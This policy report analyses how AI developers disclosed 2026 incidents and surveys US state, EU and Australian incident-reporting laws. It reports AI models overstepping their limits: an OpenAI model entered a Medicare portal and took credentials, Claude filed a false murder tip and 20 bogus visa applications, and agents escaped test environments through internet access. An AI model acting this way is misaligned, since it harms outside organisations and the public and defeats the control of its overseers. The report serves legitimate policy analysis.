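On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test sessions. It added a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these sessions in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

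Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and the company's model Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic set a good example in correcting its own report. It stated what it had missed and why, then searched far more widely than before. But the gap came to light because the company was preparing records for an outside evaluator, and it might otherwise have lasted longer.

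The correction also added a newly found incident from January 2026, four months before the tests in May. Anthropic attributed all four incidents to the same evaluation partner and the same kind of mistaken internet connection. If that partner was Irregular, as Irregular's statement implies, the problem had existed since at least January.

Anthropic told readers that the September assessment left out another incident, which it planned to assess separately. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

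### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to review its earlier training and testing to find other organisations its models had affected. It found several in Australia. In the most serious case, an internal model researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

Much of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents. Some additional dates in the table come from Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*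 (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The model gains access to the Medicare portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and tells the Victorian health department about a separate case |
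| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | They start checking the vulnerability, and their security chief alerts other executives |
| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau about its case |
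| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| About 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public; OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its case |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and names all four agencies |

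The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its model had done. For the next 29, its security team had a record of the breach but did not tell the agency. The last nine days were a delay within the government.

The 29 days are the hardest to defend because the agency could have used them to fix the vulnerability. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so it still existed more than a month after OpenAI had recorded it. During that month OpenAI also published its long account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had good reason not to publicise an unfixed vulnerability in a government website, but that reason did not apply to telling the website's owner.

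OpenAI's choice of address then caused further delay. It sent the email to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, which Services Australia checked once a day. Outside researchers normally use this route to report a weakness they have found, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used the weakness to get in. It wrote in the email about a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent several days confirming that it was real. If OpenAI had also telephoned a senior official and described an intrusion, the news would probably have reached ministers sooner.

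OpenAI had at least one chance to disclose the breach. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned it, according to Bot Mutiny. The company knew about the breach at the time, though Altman may not have.

Albanese revealed the breach to reporters in New York during the UN General Assembly. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* also reports criticism of the use of a public inbox. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to reveal it.

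### A wrong statement about credentials

OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained an important error about credentials, which are passwords, keys and other details that give access to a system. OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In its apology of 28 September, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. It still maintained that the model had not accessed any individual patient's records.

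The difference matters because an agency can replace its credentials if it knows someone has taken them, but may not if it believes they are safe. If the original statement was an honest account of what OpenAI had found by 10 September, the company had a duty to correct it as soon as its investigators learned otherwise, and a public apology 18 days later would have been a poor way to do it. If the investigators already knew about the credentials on 10 September, the email contained a false statement. The published extracts do not show which happened, or whether OpenAI corrected the error privately before it apologised.

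The email was otherwise fairly informative. OpenAI named the affected page, described in general terms what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia took 12 days to contact the company for details.

OpenAI notified the other agencies in stages, perhaps because their cases were less clear. It said it was unsure how much of the information its models retrieved from the Victorian system should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the last agency it told, the models had tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public. The institute would still have wanted to know about the attempts. By early October, the number of Australian government websites involved had risen to at least five, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by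 Australian inquiry* (2026).

### The apology and the hearing

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for what its models had done and for how it had handled the response. It said it had planned to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology on 6 October before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman declined to attend, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon testified that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more facts first. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information" and to use all the right channels. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

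Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. To the company's credit, it had looked for old incidents that nobody else had noticed and reported them to the organisations concerned. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its models had acted in unintended ways. It was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, which Kwon said would go back to November 2025.

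At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. If it had found any, he said, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

The government set up a task force and began to consider whether the breach had violated Australian law. It also reviewed its own performance. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers developers' reporting obligations and how agencies escalate incidents and share information. Ministers plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

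### Visa applications and a false police tip

Three days after Orr's testimony, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, Claude had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It had also sent the State Department 20 applications for temporary visas, one in May and 19 in August.

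*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, then briefed the White House and published its report on 9 October. It therefore took at least eight days to notify the State Department. This was much faster than OpenAI's 29 days in Australia, but long for the "matter of days" that Orr had described to the Australian committee that same week. Anthropic may have needed some of the time to establish which agencies its models had contacted.

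Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name any of the organisations. Anthropic said it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. It also acknowledged that it was giving less detail than usual. The report covered the visa applications only under a general category for sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The public learned how many visa applications there were from a State Department official, who told Axios that the department had not processed any of them and that its systems had not been compromised.

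The concern about exposing weaknesses makes sense for some incidents, such as one in which Claude exploited a flaw in a server's software. It is less convincing for the visa applications, which went through a form anyone can fill in. A request from the agency to remain anonymous would be a better reason, but Anthropic could still have published the number of false applications without identifying the agency.

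Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had reported in July and September. The police had marked the tip as spam, which supports the claim of minimal impact. But the Philadelphia police were more concerned with the delay, and called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A developer that grades incidents by what they reveal about its model may put a false murder tip near the bottom of its list, but a detective who might have followed it up would not. In September, Anthropic had likewise scanned for cases at least as severe as the four it already knew about, so the reassuring result did not mean there was nothing else to report.

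The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. In a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It called the process "not optional" but did not specify a deadline or a penalty.

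The task force also told Anthropic that it expected full transparency to the organisations involved and to the public. Some of those organisations had asked Anthropic not to name them, so the company could not fully satisfy both them and the task force.

### Voluntary documents and the AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the European AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The cases under investigation were reportedly OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July.

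Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed part of this on 9 October. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name any company or call the voluntary documents inadequate, so that judgement rests on Euronews's reporting.

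If the report is right, this is the closest any authority came in 2026 to finding that a developer's disclosure to a regulator was incomplete. A company can answer every question put to it and still leave a regulator needing more, particularly when the company chose the documents, so "insufficient" does not imply "misleading". The AI Office already knew roughly what had happened from public accounts, so it knew what to ask about, unlike the California DMV after Cruise's first briefing. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing.

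### The reasons for waiting

OpenAI's explanation for its delay in Australia deserves some sympathy. Its investigators were searching billions of old training and test runs, and many suspicious sessions were presumably harmless. If OpenAI had warned about each one, security teams at dozens of organisations might have spent days looking for break-ins that never happened. A premature notice can also contain errors that the company later has to retract.

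But these are mainly reasons to delay a complete account. Services Australia did not need to know why the model had acted as it did to close the gap in its portal, and OpenAI's silence left that known weakness open. The extra month did not prevent an error, since OpenAI's email was wrong about the credentials. Anthropic, by contrast, published quickly in July after a limited search, missed an incident and added it six weeks later. The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but Anthropic's early report did little obvious damage by being incomplete.

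Keeping details from the public is easier to justify. A developer should not publish a way into someone else's system before the owner has had time to fix it, and the owner may reasonably want to tell its own customers first. Neither reason applies once the owner has fixed the problem and spoken publicly about it.

Much of the delay came before any of these decisions. Anthropic found the January incident in August and took more than three months to notice the visa application from May. Irregular's customers learned in late July about tests in May. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened any of these periods.

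How officials treat late disclosures also matters. If a developer thinks anyone else has only a 2% chance of discovering an old incident, the sanction needed to deter withholding is more than 49 times the developer's loss from disclosing, which is hardly realistic. OpenAI may have thought the chance was higher after the Hugging Face incident, when outsiders were examining its records. Still, if governments respond to a voluntary notice as harshly as to a discovered cover-up, the next developer has less reason to search its old logs.

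### Whether any developer lost permission

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have withdrawn or suspended a model because of how its developer disclosed one of these incidents. The US government forced an Anthropic model off the market in June, but that was before Hugging Face reported its breach and before Anthropic disclosed any of the incidents described here.

One reason is that there was usually no permit to suspend. Another is that several of the models were not on sale. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so a ban on releasing it would have changed nothing. The danger arose while OpenAI was training and testing the model on its own computers. The California DMV took dangerous cars off the road by suspending Cruise's permits, but a comparable order after the Medicare breach would have had to stop or restrict OpenAI's internal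 work.

The developers lost some goodwill. Pearlman describes OpenAI and Anthropic as seeking a "social licence" in Australia, where they want to expand their data centres and research. A survey there in August found that 44% of people saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. The survey came before the Medicare breach was public, so it shows public opinion before OpenAI's apology and doesn't measure the effect of the breach. The Australian government still wanted the companies to invest.

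### The incidents compared

The table treats the incidents in Irregular's tests separately, because the four developers disclosed them at different times.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notices | What was missing or wrong at first | Who made it public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | Public statement on 21 July; report to the AI Office; longer account on 26 August | Details that OpenAI published five weeks later | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | METR investigation; reported EU request for information |
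| Anthropic: cyber tests | May, with one incident in January | By 30 July; the January incident in August | Public reports on 30 July and 9 September; notices to those affected | The January incident; the cause shared with other developers | Anthropic | Reported EU request for information |
| OpenAI and Meta: Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Public by August | The cause shared with other developers | The two companies | No known penalty |
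| Google: Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Public confirmation by 18 September | Any public account for about seven weeks | Google, in a Bloomberg report | No known penalty |
| OpenAI: Australian agencies | June | By mid-August | Notices on 10, 18 and 24 September | Access to credentials in the Medicare case | Australia's Prime Minister | Apology, parliamentary hearing, task force and government review |
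| Anthropic: real websites | May to August | Late September | State Department on 8 October; White House and public on 9 October | In the public report, the agencies' names and the number of visa applications | Anthropic and government officials | White House demand for immediate reporting by all developers |

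## What AI developers must report, and who can stop a deployment

California was the only American state with an incident-reporting law for advanced AI models in force during 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required reports about the most powerful models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2026. Of these laws, only the EU's lets an authority take a model off the market.

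The American columns of this table are based on *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
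| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
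| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to halt a model | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### What the American states count as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It must be one of these:

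1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in a listed way, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or expert help with a biological weapon.
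3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 fell outside this definition. The first three categories require an injury or a billion-dollar loss, and neither is known to have occurred. The fourth requires no injury, but it applies only if the model deceived its own developer, and a model can enter a stranger's computer without doing so.

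The exception for tests covers only the behavior a test is designed to elicit. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so if a model deceives the company running the test, that could still count. But the developer would also have to conclude that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and none of the laws specifies how much of an increase is material. Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definition.

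An earlier version of New York's law would have covered more incidents. It included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical or administrative controls. Several of the 2026 incidents would have fitted one of these descriptions, although someone would still have had to judge whether they suggested that a model could cause critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

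The state laws give officials some information about what happens before a release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Many of the 2026 incidents began in internal training and testing, but these summaries cover risk assessments, so a developer could file one every quarter without describing any incident.

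### Late, misleading and incomplete reports

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room to finish an investigation before reporting. OpenAI said it delayed in Australia so that it could finish investigating first.

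The required report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states must also have a place to note whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report". Correction seems to be optional, since the laws use "shall" for the first report. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, must file a supplement when it obtains information missing from its first report.

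The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This covers half-truths, but a developer that leaves a material fact out of a report, and implies nothing about it, may not break the rule. An earlier version of New York's law also prohibited materially misleading omissions, according to National Law Review. All three laws excuse good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest report based on early findings should therefore be safe, so developers have one less reason to delay reporting.

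Only developers with revenue above $500 million face these civil penalties, but smaller developers of frontier models must also report. In each state, only the attorney general can sue to collect them. IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, notes that the New York law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

For the smallest company that California can fine, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the deterrence model from earlier, a penalty of that size does little to encourage disclosure. If a developer thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the penalty makes disclosure cheaper only when disclosure would cost less than about $111,000, and a single lost contract could cost more than that. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's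 *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

None of the reporting sections requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger requires notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public learns little from the reports either, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029.

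### Employees who know what a report left out

Employees revealed the missing reports about the Ancure device, so protection for insiders can matter as much as a fine. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

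Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

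The whistleblower protection has the same gap as the reporting duty. An engineer who knew about the Medicare breach in August and wanted to warn Services Australia would have had trouble using it, because a foreign agency is not a listed recipient and the breach fell well short of a catastrophic risk. Other California whistleblower laws might have protected the engineer. Illinois copied most of California's protections for AI whistleblowers but not the shifted burden of proof, and New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

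### Filing a form before operating a model

Illinois comes closer than California to requiring a permit. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. New York has a similar requirement, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

But the statement contains the company's name, addresses, owners and contact details. The Illinois agency does not assess the model before accepting the statement, and the law gives the agency no power to withdraw it after an incident. A company that fails to file, or does not correct false information in its statement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense.

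Lawmakers in New York and California considered going further. New York's 2025 bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and to report incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and lengthened the reporting deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

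### Deadlines and powers in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the law's term for the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not define that phrase in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does:

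| Serious incident | First report due after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Because the developer reports in stages, corrections are a required part of the process. If the Medicare breach had happened at a European agency and had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would have been due by 17 August, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

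Developers can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The Commission can also demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91, and its request must mention the possible fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

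The fines are far larger than the American ones. Article 101 allows up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless omission in an answer can be enough for a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request can face the same fine as one that gives the Commission an incomplete answer. The Act doesn't list an incomplete answer as a ground for withdrawal, so the Commission would probably fine the provider for it, but need evidence of danger or of another breach to remove the model.

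### Whether an escape during testing is a serious incident

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act required the report, because the model was still in testing and the harm may not have been of a kind the Act covers.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) (roughly, "when unreleased AI models come to the law's attention"), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a structural gap. The duty to report falls on companies that place a model on the market, so a model that its developer never means to release might never trigger it.

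The opposing reading relies on the Act's purpose. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". It would be odd to require providers to reduce risks from development but exempt every incident that occurs during it from reporting. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this argument supports the reading but does not settle it. The argument is also unnecessary if the model was already on the market when the incident occurred, because the exclusion covers only models that have not yet reached it.

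The dispute about harm is over whether the Hugging Face incident meets the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the incident arguably caused none of these. They acknowledge that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

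In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, an intrusion could be reportable because the model took personal data, while a similar intrusion that reached only public statistics would not be. A developer would then have to find out what its model had taken before it knew whether it had to file a report, and the investigation could easily take longer than a five-day deadline allows.

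The broader reading suits a safety law better, since regulators learn little from incidents they hear about only after someone has been seriously hurt. But a company facing a fine could reasonably argue that the text did not give it clear notice. OpenAI's report doesn't show which reading is correct, because companies sometimes report out of caution.

The Commission could fine OpenAI or Anthropic for an incomplete or misleading answer even if the original incident was not reportable. Both companies also provide models on the European market, so the Commission can question them about how they comply with the Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in late November the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents.

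### Federal demands without a statute

No single federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about the safety of its products. An alarming test result that exposes no personal data and costs investors nothing may trigger none of these duties.

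The White House tried to close the gap in October 2026, when its Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies that immediate notification was "not optional". The task force named no penalty, and prosecutors would have difficulty punishing a company for staying silent. A charge of concealment requires a legal duty to disclose, which a press statement probably does not create. A developer would face much more legal risk for answering an official's question falsely than for never reporting the incident.

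OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had already signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Audits might uncover an incident that a company had missed or kept quiet about, but a promise to undergo them is weaker than a duty to report by a deadline.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

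The federal government can halt a model's deployment without an AI law. According to Conner's account in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

Congress gave the department these powers to protect national security and serve foreign policy by controlling who may receive sensitive technology, not to punish poor incident reporting. The order also came before Anthropic disclosed any of its 2026 incidents, so it can't have been a response to how the company described them. The order resembles the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX more than the suspension of Cruise, because the authority did not have to accuse the company of hiding anything.

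Export rules also require candour. A company seeking a licence may not mislead the Commerce Department or conceal a material fact from it, and must report later changes to what it stated. This could matter if developers come to depend on export licences. Even then, not every late incident notice would be an export violation, and a court might well question whether a false police tip was relevant to exports.

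The June order still gives the White House's demand for notification some force. A developer that has seen two models disappear from the market within the year may not want to test whether the government would find a legal basis for removing another. But this threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because the developer can't tell which facts it must report, or by when, to avoid a removal.

### Halts that OpenAI imposed on itself

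On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

These pauses covered work that a market ban would have missed. The Commerce Department's order took models away from Anthropic's customers, while OpenAI stopped work on models that had no customers yet. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, faster than a regulator could by letter.

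The disadvantage is that OpenAI alone decided when the danger was serious enough to act, what to stop and when to resume. By contrast, after the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could carry passengers without a driver again. OpenAI did publish some of the changes it made, including an end to live internet access during frontier training. But a company could also pause without telling anyone, and officials would then lose a useful sign that something had gone wrong.

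Voluntary safety pauses are still worth encouraging, because the developer usually knows about a problem first. If regulators treated each pause as an admission of guilt, developers would have a reason to keep training. A reporting rule could leave the decision to pause with the developer but require it to report any safety pause over a certain length, the reason for it, and the conditions for restarting.

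### Proposals in Congress and Australia

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This approval would be a full permit, which a developer could then lose. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making officials less dependent on what developers choose to report. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the new regulator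 could block a dangerous model.

Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The bill would cover behaviour that the state definitions miss because nobody has yet been hurt.

Australia has made more political progress but has less in writing. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare breach. Under the third, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation sets no deadline, although news coverage presented its acceptance as a decision to require reports. The government does not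 plan to introduce its bill until 2027.

The fourth recommendation is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. It is modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. If the government adopted both recommendations, it would combine compulsory reports with protected ones, much as American aviation does.

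The review also recommended exploring criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another option is to make it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model causes. Albanese has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to be criminally liable, because he considers it "almost impossible to fine them enough". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare breach, and Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

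## Disclosure norms for AI developers after a serious failure

The laws of 2026 let developers decide most of what goes into an incident report. In September, after news reports that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, OpenAI admitted that it had no settled practice for disclosing incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a company post saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents of misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what people intended). OpenAI published its standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

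*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four choices in designing a reporting system: which events to cover, what information to require, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Company pledges, the review of Cruise and recent research suggest nine more specific norms. Few of their proponents phrased them as rules, so the wording under each heading is a draft that a developer could adopt.

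### State the worst known fact first

Developers should begin every notice and briefing with the most serious thing they know has happened to the recipient. They should state it in plain words, even if a video or data file also shows it.

Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise came close to the norm of putting the worst fact first. In findings that Cruise published verbatim, the law firm called it "fundamentally flawed" for a company to let a video of a serious accident replace its duty to "affirmatively and fully inform these regulators of all relevant facts". Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of Cruise's briefings, but officials would have heard a spoken description. The firm did not say what order the facts should come in, but putting the worst one first guards against meetings that run out of time and officials who stop reading.

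Cruise's leaders had a reason not to open with the dragging, because early news reports wrongly implied that their car had caused the accident and this might have made that impression worse. But they could have disclosed the dragging and corrected the impression in one sentence: "Our car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path."

A developer and a recipient may also disagree about which fact is worst. Anthropic considered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police minor, but the police disagreed. Under the wording "to the recipient", the police's judgment prevails because they have to decide what to do about the tip.

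### Send a first notice before the investigation ends

Within 24 hours of having good reason to believe a serious incident has happened, AI developers should send a first notice with the facts they have.

OpenAI has similarly promised Australia that if it finds more affected agencies, it will notify them "promptly and directly with the information available", according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told Australia's parliament that the company had begun reporting data security incidents immediately, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Neither promise specifies a number of hours. A 24-hour limit would have given Services Australia four more weeks to repair its Medicare portal.

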